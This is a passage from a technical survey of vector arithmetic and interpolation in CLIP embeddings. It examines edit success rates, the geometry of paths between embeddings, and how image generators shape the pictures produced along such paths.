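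The out-of-distribution score measures how easily edited vectors can be told apart from real image embeddings. It is the accuracy of the best classifier that uses only each vector's distance to its tenth-nearest target image. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't tell them apart, and 1 means it always can. The retrieval score in the table is the average of how often the target ranks in the top 10 and how often it ranks in the top 50 of 256 images. Random guessing would score about 12%.

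| Model | Out-of-distribution score: ordinary / restricted | Retrieval: source image only | Retrieval: ordinary edit | Retrieval: restricted edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.97 / 0.77 | 56.7% | 68.1% | 68.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.95 / 0.76 | 63.0% | 74.3% | 75.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.86 / 0.68 | 64.7% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.87 / 0.72 | 66.9% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
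| SigLIP | 0.99 / 0.70 | 68.6% | 79.4% | 81.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.99 / 0.61 | 68.3% | 78.7% | 79.8% |

(For the first model, an appendix gives the restricted score as 0.63 instead of 0.77.)

The restricted edits are much closer to real image embeddings, though still distinguishable from them. Retrieval improves by only 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points, as expected if the text-specific directions are nearly perpendicular to the differences between images. The source image alone achieves most of the retrieval score, so the caption contributes only the 10 to 15 points that the ordinary edit adds.

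These results come from autoencoder reconstructions, which lose some of the information in the original embeddings. They also don't show how far an edit using the difference between two text embeddings would drift from real images. Subtraction already cancels the text mean, so restricting the directions should make less difference for such edits.

### Which edits fail

*When Does Embedding Arithmetic Fail?* (Hong and Yu, 2026) tests edits to satellite and aerial images. A typical edit subtracts "water" from a harbour and adds "runway" to get an airport. Across four CLIP-based models and five datasets, edits succeeded 88% of the time for well-separated concepts but 42% for structurally similar classes. Hong and Yu attribute 40% to 60% of the failures to entanglement, meaning that related concepts occupy overlapping parts of the space.

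Similar classes are also harder to tell apart without any arithmetic. A comparison with SIMAT's ceiling, the score for retrieving images with the target caption alone, would show how much of the drop from 88% to 42% comes from the edit and how much from ordinary confusion between classes.

Some failures can be predicted before trying the edit. Hong and Yu calculate an entanglement score from the text embeddings alone and use it to rank edits by their risk of failure. In the best case, a failed edit had an 82% chance of ranking as riskier than a successful one, compared with 50% for a random ranking. For the most predictable model, the average over datasets was 67.5%, which is useful but far from reliable.

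They also report that embedding geometry doesn't reliably predict how well arithmetic works, with a correlation of 0.30 and a p-value of 0.20. This is weak evidence against a link. These figures match a sample of 20 data points, one for each combination of model and dataset. With so few, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.66, so the true correlation could be zero or fairly strong.

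Other studies do find a link. Uselis and colleagues found that models with more additive embeddings recognised unseen combinations better, though they tested classifiers rather than edits. Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with extra loss terms that spread the embeddings out and pull matching pairs together. Compared with the ordinary loss, this reduced the distance between the image and text means from 0.66 to 0.14 or less and raised the SIMAT score from 36.0% to 42.2–42.5%.

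This is more direct evidence than a correlation across different models, because only the loss differed. But the constant part of the gap cancels in SIMAT edits, so the improvement probably comes from the other changes to the embeddings. Fahim and colleagues also compared the models only at λ = 1. The original CLIP more than doubled its score when λ rose from 1 to 3, so the model trained with the ordinary loss might score just as well with a longer step. In that case, the new terms would have changed the best step length without making the directions more accurate.

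By contrast, in the experiments by Couairon and colleagues, models that were better at matching images with captions were not much better at edits. Replacing a ResNet-50 image encoder with CLIP's raised the accuracy of finding the right caption from 25% to 45%, but raised the SIMAT score only from 44.5% to 48.2%.

These findings can be compatible because they concern different properties of the embeddings and different kinds of comparison. The entanglement score is a geometric measure that partly predicts which pairs of concepts will cause problems within a model. We would need many more than 20 data points, with λ tuned separately for each model, to establish whether geometry can also predict which of several models is best at arithmetic.

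## Paths between two embeddings: what is guaranteed and what is not

An edit adds the difference between two text embeddings to an image's embedding. Interpolation moves gradually from one embedding to another by adding a growing share of the difference between them to the first. Much of what people find along the way would appear between any two vectors, though they often read the points in between as intermediate concepts.

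### Straight lines and arcs

Linear interpolation between embeddings u and v takes the points

$$(1-t)\,u + t\,v, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Spherical interpolation, or slerp, follows the arc of the sphere that joins them:

$$\mathrm{slerp}(u,v;t) = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,u + \frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,v,$$

where u and v have length 1 and θ is the angle between them. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* uses slerp to blend two images, and *Language-Informed Visual Concept Learning* (2023) applies it to CLIP features to make hybrids such as a cross between cherries and bananas.

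A straight line between u and v passes inside the sphere, so the points between them have length less than 1. Scaling those points back to length 1 puts them on the same arc as slerp, because both formulas add u and v with positive weights. The two paths differ only in how fast they move along the arc. If u and v have a cosine of 0.2, which is an angle of 78 degrees, then at t = 0.25 the straight line points 17.0 degrees away from u and slerp points 19.6 degrees away, but they agree at the midpoint.

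Search and zero-shot classification ignore vector length, so the choice between a straight line and slerp affects only the spacing of the points. The choice matters more when a generator uses the vector's length, since the straight line's midpoint in this example has a length of only 0.775. It also matters if someone subtracts the mean embedding first, because slerp then follows a different path, along an arc around the mean instead of the origin. A straight line stays the same once the mean is added back.

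### The midpoint is close to everything

Suppose that u and v have length 1 and cosine c. Their sum has length $\sqrt{2+2c}$, so the midpoint m, scaled to length 1, satisfies

$$m \cdot u = \frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2+2c}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}},$$

and the same holds for v. With c = 0.2, the midpoint has a cosine of 0.775 with each end, whatever the two concepts are. Even perpendicular vectors have a midpoint with a cosine of 0.71 to both. Closeness to both ends is therefore no evidence of an intermediate meaning.

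The midpoint also tends to be closer to unrelated items than either endpoint is, because it points in the same direction as the sum of the endpoints, and even an unrelated embedding can have a high cosine with that sum. *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP* (Levi and Gilboa, 2025) measured the embeddings of 5,000 COCO photographs, and its figures imply an average cosine of about 0.47 between two random photographs. The midpoint of two such photographs would have an average cosine of about 0.55 with the other photographs.

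They also found that photographs of common scenes lie closer to the mean embedding than photographs of unusual scenes do. The midpoint between two distinctive pictures is therefore in a region where CLIP tends to place commonplace ones.

### Smooth scores and unbroken labels

Let w be the text embedding of a label, with cosines a and b to the two ends. Along the arc, its score is

$$\frac{a\,\sin((1-t)\theta) + b\,\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta},$$

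a piece of a sine wave with at most one peak. The whole curve depends only on a, b and θ, so plotting it at 50 points adds nothing to what the endpoints already tell us. With c = 0.2, a label that scores 0.25 at both ends rises smoothly to 0.32 in the middle, whether it is "teenager" or "tax return".

A label that scores highest at both ends of the path also scores highest everywhere in between. If "dog" beats "cat" by $\Delta_u$ at one end and by $\Delta_v$ at the other, then a fraction $t$ of the way along the straight line it leads by $(1-t)\Delta_u + t\Delta_v$, which is positive whenever both leads are. Scaling to length 1 doesn't change which label is ahead. *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any linear classifier, the region assigned to each label is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between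 any two of its points.

If two embeddings are both labeled "dog", every point on the path between them is therefore labeled "dog" too. More generally, a label that stops being the top match along a path can't become the top match again. These guarantees don't hold for slerp around the mean, whose path leaves the arc between u and v.

Convexity attracts attention because the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed it as a mark of natural concepts. Gärdenfors, Jost and Warglien (2018), in *From Actions to Effects*, define a point z as lying between x and y when the distances add up, $d(x,y) = d(x,z) + d(z,y)$. A region is convex if it contains every point between any two of its members. *The Geometry and Dynamics of Meaning* connects convexity with prototype theory, in which people judge category membership by similarity to a typical example. In a metric space such as this one, assigning every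 point to its nearest prototype produces convex regions.

CLIP's zero-shot classification uses text embeddings as prototypes and assigns each image to the class with the nearest one. The resulting regions would be convex even if we replaced the text embeddings with random vectors, so their convexity can't show that CLIP has learned natural concepts.

The guarantees also don't determine which label scores highest at the midpoint. Suppose that "child" scores 0.28 for a photograph of a child and 0.20 for one of an adult, and that "adult" scores the reverse. Before scaling, both score 0.24 at the midpoint. "Teenager" would outscore them there if it scored 0.25 at both ends, but "family portrait" would score higher still with 0.26 at both ends. The calculation can't distinguish a concept that lies between the two ends from one that matches both.

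### Whether real inputs lie near the path

One can test whether a path stays near real images by measuring the distance from each point on it to, say, the tenth-nearest image in a collection of real images, and comparing this with the same distance for real images held out of the collection. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a distance of this kind to evaluate edits. Paths between random pairs serve as the control. If the path from a child to an adult is as far from real images as the path from a child to a bridge, its points are not especially plausible as people of intermediate age.

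Levi and Gilboa measured CLIP's image embeddings before scaling to length 1, since some generators receive them unscaled. After they subtracted the mean, the embeddings had an average length of 7.59 with a standard deviation of only 0.44, and none lay near the mean. The image embeddings therefore occupy a thin shell, which is an ellipsoid rather than a sphere because they vary much more in some directions than in others. Text embeddings occupy a separate shell, and neither shell is centred on the origin.

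We can estimate where straight paths run from Levi and Gilboa's numbers, though they don't calculate this themselves. The embeddings of two random photographs are about perpendicular once the mean is subtracted, so the midpoint of the straight path between them is about $7.59/\sqrt{2}$, or 5.4, from the mean, which is five standard deviations inside the shell. The midpoint of ordinary slerp, which keeps the embeddings' original length, is about 6.4 from the mean, still almost three standard deviations inside.

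Random vectors from a normal distribution in 512 dimensions also form a thin, hollow shell, and their midpoints also fall in the hollow, so this is not special to CLIP. The result still matters for generators that require input vectors of a realistic length.

#### An arc around the mean

Levi and Gilboa propose an alternative, vertical slerp, that moves the centre of the arc:

$$\mathrm{vslerp}(u,v;t,\alpha) = \mathrm{slerp}(u-\alpha \bar z,\; v-\alpha \bar z;\; t) + \alpha \bar z,$$

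where $\bar z$ is the mean image embedding and slerp uses the formula above without scaling the vectors to length 1. With α = 0 this is ordinary slerp. With α = 1 the path stays at about the same distance from the mean as its endpoints, so it avoids the hollow interior. That doesn't ensure that real images lie nearby, since a random direction at the same distance would also be on the path's sphere.

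They mainly hold t fixed, vary α, and turn the resulting vectors into pictures. In their examples, which include a lamp and a vase, ordinary slerp produces a series of different objects, while varying α produces variations of one object.

The formula suggests why. If A and B are slerp's two weights, the result is

$$A\,u + B\,v - \alpha\,(A+B-1)\,\bar z.$$

At a fixed t, changing α mostly changes the vector's length and how much of the mean the formula subtracts. The balance between the two endpoints changes only slightly, so the object is unlikely to change. The evidence is a set of selected pictures, with no success rate.

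#### Measuring how typical a point is

One way to check points on a path is to estimate their likelihood. Betser, Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *Whitened CLIP as a Likelihood Surrogate of Images and Captions*, whiten the embeddings and treat them as draws from a standard normal distribution, so shorter whitened vectors count as more likely. This score can mislead for interpolation because the average of two independent whitened embeddings has about half their squared length, so the midpoint would count as more likely than either real image. The mean of all the embeddings would score highest, although no photographs lie there. A better test is whether a whitened vector's length is typical of real embeddings.

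Even that answer depends on the scaling. Levi and Gilboa report that whitened image embeddings have an average length of 22.3, with a standard deviation of 4.0. The midpoint of a straight line between two of them would have a length of about 16, only 1.6 standard deviations below the average, compared with five before whitening.

A single shell may also be too simple a description. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, model the embeddings as a mixture of many clusters, each centred on one direction. They used it to separate COCO photographs from pictures of other subjects. When set to accept 95% of the COCO photographs, the mixture wrongly accepted 48% of the other pictures, while a single normal distribution accepted 68%. The mixture also ignores vector length, so the improvement may not come entirely from the clusters.

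If embeddings form clusters, a path between clusters probably crosses a sparse region, though Yu and colleagues don't measure density along such paths. They found that the single normal distribution gave captions about rare concepts systematically lower likelihoods than captions about common ones, and that the mixture greatly reduced this bias. A point with a low estimated likelihood on such a path could therefore represent something unusual but real.

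### Whether intermediate cases come in order

If the path from a child to an old person passed through intermediate ages, faces of those ages should lie near it and in the right order. To test this, one can find the point on the path closest to each face, check whether these points are in order of age, and measure how far each face is from the path. The control is a path between two random people of the same age, where other faces should not be in order of age.

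Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, looked for a direction in the embedding space along which images are ordered by age, crowd size or another attribute. They fitted the direction to labelled images and tested it on new ones, checking the order of the images but not the distances between them. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is perfect and about 0 if there is no relation.

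| Attribute | Untrained encoders (average) | CLIP ViT-B/32 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Adience dataset) | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Crowd size (UCF-QNRF dataset) | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Decade of the photograph | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Head tilted up or down | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Head turned left or right | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Head tilted sideways | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Training gives CLIP an ordered direction for age, but not for every continuous attribute. It fails for head position, possibly because its training captions rarely mention which way a head is turned. DINOv2, which learns from images alone, does much better on head position.

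Interpolation uses two endpoints and no fitted direction. Sonthalia and colleagues also tested this case, using the difference between one image from each extreme as the direction. On Adience, the average rank correlation was still about 0.75. This is good evidence that the order often holds for age but isn't guaranteed by the mathematics. However, the experiment didn't include the control with two random people.

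Directions taken from text did worse than fitted ones. For CLIP models on Adience, Sonthalia and colleagues tried 100 pairs of prompts describing opposite extremes. The difference between the prompts in the best pair reached 0.78, compared with 0.92 for a fitted direction. For the decade of a photograph, the text direction reached 0.45, compared with 0.79. The fitted directions also depended partly on the dataset. The age directions from two collections of faces had a cosine of only 0.36, though this is far above chance.

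Images can be in the right order along the direction between two embeddings without lying near the path between them. If a child, a teenager and an adult had the embeddings (−1, 0), (0, 5) and (1, 0), they would be in the right order along the horizontal axis, but the teenager would be far from the line between the other two. For vectors of length 1, ranking images along the direction v − u means ranking them by $x\cdot v - x\cdot u$, which is how much more they resemble v than u, regardless of how close they are to the path.

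#### Evidence from language models

Research on language models shows that representations can be ordered along a curve but not along a straight line. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) examines this for colours, years and dates. Cosine similarity reflects distance along the curve only for nearby points, so the cosine between two distant endpoints may reveal little about what lies between them.

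In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested paths between internal vectors in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its internal vectors for each correct answer. They then replaced the model's internal vector with 50 points in turn, either along a straight line between two answers' averages or along a smooth curve through all the averages.

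The model's answers moved through the days in order along the curve, but along the straight line they jumped between days that aren't adjacent. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes became more probable than any single day. The results were similar for months, letters and ages.

The curve succeeds partly by construction, because it passes through the average vector for every intermediate answer, and we would expect the model to answer "Wednesday" at the average for Wednesday. The straight line's failure is more informative, but it doesn't transfer directly to CLIP. The language model processes the altered vector through further layers, so its answers can change abruptly. CLIP compares its final embedding with text by a dot product, so scores must change smoothly along a path, although an intermediate label can still never have the highest score at any point on it.

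### Whether unrelated concepts intervene

One could test whether unrelated concepts appear on a path between two embeddings by finding the closest caption at many points along it, using a large collection that includes many irrelevant captions. People who don't know the order of the endpoints could then judge whether each caption belongs between them. Repeating this with random pairs of endpoints would show how often people find a plausible connection where none was expected.

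Two papers have retrieved the items nearest to points along a path between embeddings. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) moves in 50 steps from an image to the average of all training embeddings and retrieves the nearest caption at each step. Whole segments of the path often return the same caption. This is expected from convexity, since each caption can be nearest on only one unbroken stretch of the path. *Compositional Entailment Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2024) also retrieves real images and captions along paths between two images, and compares CLIP with models that use hyperbolic space. The paper presents these results as examples, so we can't tell how often an unrelated item appears.

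The size of the caption collection affects both kinds of error. In a small collection, the nearest caption may be a poor match that is returned only because nothing closer is available. A larger collection is more likely to contain a caption like "family portrait" that fits both ends better than a true intermediate does. A test should therefore report results for several collections, including one without the expected intermediate captions.

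### Paths through real neighbours

A path that steps only between embeddings of real inputs avoids empty regions. The usual method links each embedding to its nearest neighbours, then finds the shortest route along those links between the two chosen embeddings.

Tětková and colleagues used such routes for a stricter test of convexity. They linked every input to its ten nearest neighbours, found the shortest routes between inputs with the same predicted label, and measured what share of the stops also had that label. They didn't test CLIP, but their results show that the two kinds of path can differ. In the last layer of a network for images of blood cells, straight lines between cells with the same label kept that label 100% of the time, as the proof requires. For routes through neighbours, the figure was 78.4%, rising to 98.9% after they trained the network to recognise the cell types. With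 random labels, it was about 13%.

Scores for neighbour routes can be low, so high scores are evidence of learned structure. A low score can mean that a label covers several separate clusters, with other labels in between. Jensen (2025), in *Peeking inside AI brains*, an announcement from the researchers' university, states that a model learns a specialist task better if its regions are more convex. In the 2023 paper, however, the correlation between a class's convexity before specialist training and the model's accuracy on that class afterwards was only 0.22 for neighbour routes and 0.24 for straight lines.

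*Visualizing Semantic Walks* (Baluja and Marwood, 2022) built a network of 8,000 prompts, such as "a painting of a bird by Claude Monet", by combining 500 nouns with 16 painters. The route from a baby to a grandmother, both painted by Van Gogh, went through kid, daughter, girl, woman and aunt. Every step is a real prompt, and the route is closer to a sequence of intermediate concepts than anything a straight line between the two embeddings guarantees.

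However, the number of stops depends on the power to which the researchers raise the distances. Baluja and Marwood linked every prompt to every other, and with ordinary distances a direct link is never longer than a detour. If only that link is removed, the shortest route needs just one stop. Routes with more stops appear when the distances are raised to a higher power, which increases large steps proportionally more than small ones. With squared distances, two steps of length 1 add up to 2, whereas one step of length 2 counts as 4. A higher power therefore favours more and smaller steps, whether or not the concepts form a natural sequence.

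Small steps don't guarantee a sensible route either. The path from a cave by Vermeer to a café by Seurat went through oil, paint, sand, earth, country and town. Each step is fairly easy to explain, but few people would say that paint lies between a cave and a café. The path from buttons to a casino went through a coin, an orange, fruit, an apple and oil. These pairs of endpoints are much like the random pairs a controlled test would need, and they show that the method finds a chain of associations even between subjects with no obvious intermediates. Baluja and Marwood don't report how often people find the stops sensible, or whether the stops lie near the straight path between the same endpoints.

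## Images generated along a path: the part played by the generator

Most people know interpolation from rows of pictures in which one thing gradually turns into another. A generator makes each picture from a vector on the path between two embeddings, so the pictures depend on the generator as well as the embeddings.

### How to make a sequence of pictures

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, often 25 or more, and the embedding influences each step. To make a sequence of images, researchers pick evenly spaced points on a path between two embeddings and run the generator once for each point, using the same starting noise.

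The fixed noise accounts for some of the smoothness. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Olearo, Longari and colleagues, 2025) explains that the starting noise strongly influences colours, poses and layout whatever the prompt. Pictures of a lion and a cat that start from the same noise often have a similar composition, even without interpolation.

Some people also interpolate the noise, which allows a sequence to begin and end with two existing pictures. Straight lines work badly for this because, as with embeddings, the vector at the midpoint is too short. Saito and Matsubara (2025), in *Be Tangential to Manifold*, note that this shortening leads to a loss of detail. Spherical interpolation keeps the length. Paths routed through the most probable regions also work poorly, because they tend to give over-smoothed, cartoonish pictures.

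### The DALL-E 2 demonstrations

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, which introduced DALL-E 2, popularized sequences of images generated along a path in 2022. DALL-E 2 draws pictures with a decoder trained to reproduce images from their CLIP embeddings. The decoder takes in the single pooled vector, so its paths run through the space in which CLIP compares images with texts, unlike the paths of Stable Diffusion.

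To blend two photographs, the OpenAI researchers moved along the arc between the two image embeddings and decoded each point. They describe two ways to choose the decoder's noise. The first finds the noise that would make the decoder reproduce each photograph, then interpolates between the two noise arrays. The second, which they used for their published examples, keeps the same random noise throughout. With the second method, the ends of the sequence only resemble the original photographs, but one can repeat the sequence with any number of noise samples.

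They also edited pictures using differences between text embeddings. To modernise a Victorian house, they subtracted the embedding of "a photo of a victorian house" from that of "a photo of a modern house" and scaled the difference to length 1. They then rotated the picture's embedding towards this difference, typically by a quarter to a half of the angle between them. If the two are perpendicular, this is the same as multiplying the scaled difference by a factor of 0.41 to 1, adding it to the picture's embedding and rescaling the result. Other edits turned an adult lion into a cub and a winter landscape into an autumn one.

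The researchers concluded that the intermediate pictures "naturally blend the content and style from both input images", and that the decoder makes it possible to "directly visualize what the CLIP image encoder is seeing". The examples show that one can edit pictures this way without first searching for suitable directions. They are weaker evidence about how CLIP organises concepts, because the researchers give no success rate for either kind of demonstration. The subtraction may not matter much either, since they report in a footnote that edits also worked well when they subtracted the embedding of "a photo" instead, or subtracted nothing.

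### Convincing pictures from unfamiliar vectors

The decoder learned from real images paired with their embeddings. Its training doesn't determine what it should draw for a vector far from all of those embeddings, but its output will probably still look like a picture, because it has only learned to produce pictures. A convincing picture is therefore poor evidence that the vector is meaningful.

Several results in the DALL-E 2 paper illustrate this. The researchers gave the decoder text embeddings in place of image embeddings, although the modality gap puts the two in separate regions. The decoder still produced reasonable pictures, though in the published examples it also received the caption, which must have helped. But the pictures were worse than those made from image embeddings that another network had predicted from the captions. Their Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures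 how much a set of generated pictures differs from a reference set (lower is better), was 16.55, compared with 7.99 for the predicted embeddings.

The researchers also reduced embeddings of 1,024 numbers to their 20 main directions of variation. The decoder still produced scenes with roughly the right types of objects, but the details came from the decoder rather than the embedding. When they used it to reconstruct pictures of two coloured objects, it sometimes swapped the colours. If an embedding doesn't specify which object is red, the decoder still assigns the colour to one of them, and the result looks as definite as any other picture.

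A generated picture can also differ from the label CLIP assigns to the same vector. The researchers embedded a photograph of an apple with the word "iPod" attached to it. CLIP gave the label "iPod" a probability of 99.98%, but the decoder drew apples and never an iPod. The embedding evidently contains information about both the apple and the word, and the decoder and the label comparison use different parts of it.

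Generators can be insensitive to meaningless changes too. *ELROND* (Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2026) added random vectors to the embeddings of words such as "cat" and "car" in SDXL. The pictures changed by only 0.07 to 0.10 on DreamSim, a measure of how different two pictures look. They changed by 0.22 to 0.29 when the added vectors were equally long but followed directions to which the paper had found the generator to be sensitive.

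### Separating the generator from the embedding

One could first generate the same sequence with many noise samples. If a path from a child to an adult shows a teenager with only one sample in ten, the noise matters at least as much as the embedding. Even a teenager that appears every time could come from the generator, because it produces all the images.

A stricter test would compare these images with those from a second generator, trained separately on the same embeddings. If the two generators produce images of different things at the same point, the embedding alone doesn't determine the intermediate concept. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both generators were probably trained on similar images and may add similar details where the embedding doesn't specify them.

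One can avoid the generator by retrieving the real photographs whose embeddings lie nearest to the point and checking whether they show teenagers too. This is straightforward for DALL-E 2's paths. Photographs don't have token matrices, so for Stable Diffusion one would first have to pass the interpolated end-marker vector through CLIP's final projection. That works only if the two prompts have the same number of tokens, so that their end markers are in the same row.

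Embedding the generated picture and measuring its distance from the point that produced it would also help. If this distance is much larger than it is for pictures generated from the embeddings of real photographs, the generator has probably turned a vector unlike those in its training data into a picture that fits a more typical one. As before, paths between random pairs of endpoints would serve as the control.

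### Detours and sudden jumps

Sequences often go wrong in ways that reveal the generator's influence. In *AID* (2024), He, Wang and colleagues study paths between text prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and give the example of a truck that turns into a cat by way of a bowl. They measure three properties of a sequence:

- Consistency is the average perceptual difference between neighbouring pictures. Lower is better.
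- Smoothness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of those differences, a standard measure of inequality. Four differences of 2 give a smoothness of 1, while differences of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give 0.625, although both sets have the same average.
- Fidelity is the FID between the intermediate pictures and the pictures at the ends. Lower is better.

None of these measures directly detects a bowl. A detour with even steps could score perfectly on smoothness, and it would worsen consistency only if it made the steps larger. Fidelity is also higher when the intermediate pictures resemble the endpoints, so a good hybrid may score poorly.

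He and colleagues trace the detours to the two kinds of attention in the generator. In cross-attention, the generator computes "keys" and "values" from the text. It averages the values, and the keys determine how much weight each token gets. Both are linear functions of the token matrix, so interpolating the matrices is the same as interpolating the keys and values. Self-attention works in the same way, except that the keys and values come from regions of the picture. When He and colleagues copied the self-attention keys and values from one picture into another, this also carried over the layout, but copying those of cross-attention had much less effect. Interpolating the text therefore does not stop the layout from changing from one picture to the next.

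Their method, AID, interpolates self-attention too, while keeping the picture's own keys and values alongside the interpolated ones. Without that last step, quality suffers. There are two versions, with Q standing for the emerging picture's side of the attention calculation:

$$\text{inner: } \mathrm{Attn}\big(Q,\,(1-t)K_1+tK_2,\,(1-t)V_1+tV_2\big)$$

$$\text{outer: } (1-t)\,\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K_1,V_1)+t\,\mathrm{Attn}(Q,K_2,V_2)$$

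AID also addresses sudden jumps between pictures. With five evenly spaced points, one of the four steps often changed the picture far more than the others. He et al. suspect that this happens because the embedding acts at every denoising step, which amplifies whichever prompt has more weight. They therefore place more points near the middle of the path. The table gives results for sequences of seven pictures between simple categories such as "dog" and "ship".

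| Method | Smoothness | Consistency | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text interpolation, even spacing | 0.753 | 0.365 | 118 |
| Text interpolation, adjusted spacing | 0.800 | 0.380 | 117 |
| AID, inner | 0.786 | 0.327 | 101 |
| AID, outer | 0.783 | 0.291 | 51 |

The second row uses the same path as the first but with different points on it, and it has the highest smoothness of the four. Smoothness therefore depends partly on where the samples are taken. He and colleagues chose the spacing by searching for the highest smoothness score, so some improvement on that measure was guaranteed.

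In 320 trials, people compared three image sequences for smoothness, consistency and quality, and chose the best. They preferred plain text interpolation in 9% of trials with similar objects, such as a dog and a cat, and in about 1% or less of the others. AID makes better sequences, but we can't infer from this whether the intermediate pictures show intermediate concepts.

However, the two versions of AID give direct evidence of the generator's influence. Between "banana" and "pen", the inner version produced a pen shaped like a banana, while the outer version produced an ordinary banana positioned like the pen. Both versions used the same prompts and differed only in the calculation inside the generator. Adding a third prompt, such as "A dog driving car" or "A toy named dog-car", also let He and colleagues steer a path from a dog to a car.

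### Many straight lines between two prompts

Even the straight line between two token matrices is somewhat arbitrary. Karris and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion 1.5's cross-attention ignores the order of a matrix's 77 rows. Shuffling the rows therefore leaves the generated picture the same, but it changes the points along the straight line to another prompt's matrix.

For example, a matrix whose two rows are the single numbers 0 and 10 gives the same picture as one whose rows are 10 and 0. If we interpolate between them row by row, the midpoint has rows 5 and 5, which may give a quite different picture. If we match equal numbers first, nothing changes along the path.

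Karris and colleagues therefore treat each matrix as a cloud of 77 points and use optimal transport, which here means finding the matching σ that minimises the total squared distance:

$$\min_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{77}\|x_i-y_{\sigma(i)}\|^2.$$

Each point $x_i$ then moves in a straight line to its partner $y_{\sigma(i)}$. This pairing should help most when the same word appears at different positions in the two prompts, or when one prompt is longer, because row-by-row interpolation would then mix words with padding.

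They compared this matching with the original row order and with a random matching on 10,000 pairs of captions, 1,000 from each of ten levels of similarity. They kept the noise fixed and measured the average perceptual difference between neighbouring pictures, a measure similar to AID's consistency. Optimal transport was significantly better than the original order for the six most similar groups, but not for the four least similar.

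With 1,000 pairs per group, even a small improvement can be statistically significant, and Karris and colleagues report p-values and box plots rather than the size of the gain. They also describe cases where the other two matchings introduced objects that belonged to neither prompt, and suggest that a point between two embeddings of the same class is more likely to stay in that class under optimal transport. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from individual cases, some of which they selected for large differences in path length. They acknowledge that their measure doesn't explicitly penalise changes of content.

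### Smooth in one space and jagged in another

Skierś and colleagues generated pictures with SDXL while moving in a straight line from "Person" to "Old person" in its conditioning space, where each token has 2,048 numbers from two text encoders. They kept the noise fixed, then embedded the pictures with CLIP's image encoder. The pictures seemed to change smoothly, but their CLIP embeddings did not lie on a straight line.

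They then measured 700 such paths between different concepts in three ways. The first measure, the straightness index, is the distance between a path's two ends divided by the path's length. The second is the average cosine between consecutive steps, and the third is the share of the variance along the path's main direction. The table also includes values for a half circle of ten equal steps, as an example of a smooth curve.

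| Measure in CLIP's image space | 700 paths | Straight line | Half circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straightness index | 0.17 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Cosine between consecutive steps | −0.47 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Variance along the main direction | 0.34 | 1 | 0.81 |

A fourth measure, the typical distance from the straight line between the ends, was 0.43, where a straight path would score 0.

Skierś and colleagues describe the paths as strongly curved, but the negative cosine suggests a zigzag. On a smooth curve, each step points in nearly the same direction as the last. Suppose instead that the points stay in one place apart from independent errors $e_1, e_2, e_3$, each with average squared length $\sigma^2$. Consecutive steps then share an error with opposite signs, and their typical cosine is

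$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(e_2-e_1)\cdot(e_3-e_2)]}{\mathbb{E}\|e_2-e_1\|^2}=\frac{-\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2}=-0.5.$$

The measured value is close to this, so most of the movement between neighbouring pictures seems to be jitter, with only a small drift from one concept to the other. New noise for each picture would also cause jitter, and Skierś and colleagues specify fixed noise only for their example. The straightness index of such a path also depends on the number of points, because adding more points to a zigzag makes it longer.

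The experiment is good evidence that equal steps in the generator's conditioning space can produce steps in CLIP's image space that differ in size and even direction. The generator and the image encoder are both non-linear, so a straight line in the first space need not stay straight in the second. The experiment is weaker evidence of a mismatch between CLIP and human perception, because Skierś and colleagues give only one example to support their claim that the pictures look smooth. Applying a perceptual measure such as DreamSim to all 700 paths would show whether the jitter is visible. It would also help to know how straight the path in CLIP's space is for photographs of a real gradual change, such as a person ageing.

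### What midpoints look like

Cognitive scientists use the term "conceptual blending" for combining two concepts into a new one that keeps features of both. Melzi, Peñaloza and Raganato (2023), in *Does Stable Diffusion Dream of Electric Sheep?*, asked whether the midpoint between two prompts gives such a blend. Their opening example, a "frog lizard" halfway between "frog" and "lizard", is an easy case because the two animals already have much in common.

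They tested eight pairs with Stable Diffusion 2.1, using ten noise samples for each and judging the pictures by eye. Halfway between "duck" and "elephant", three of the ten samples showed an animal with features of both. A quarter of the way from either end, most pictures showed only the nearer animal. Between "bumblebee" and "lion", the midpoint usually looked like a lion. (The prompt "bumblebee" on its own produced the robot from *Transformers* all ten times, so that end of the path wasn't an insect in the first place.)

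The images generated along one path from "butter" to "fly" included a butterfly. A butterfly isn't a mixture of butter and a fly, so the connection probably comes from the words rather than their meanings. Melzi and colleagues call this result surprising and found few recognisable blends for the other compound words they split up.

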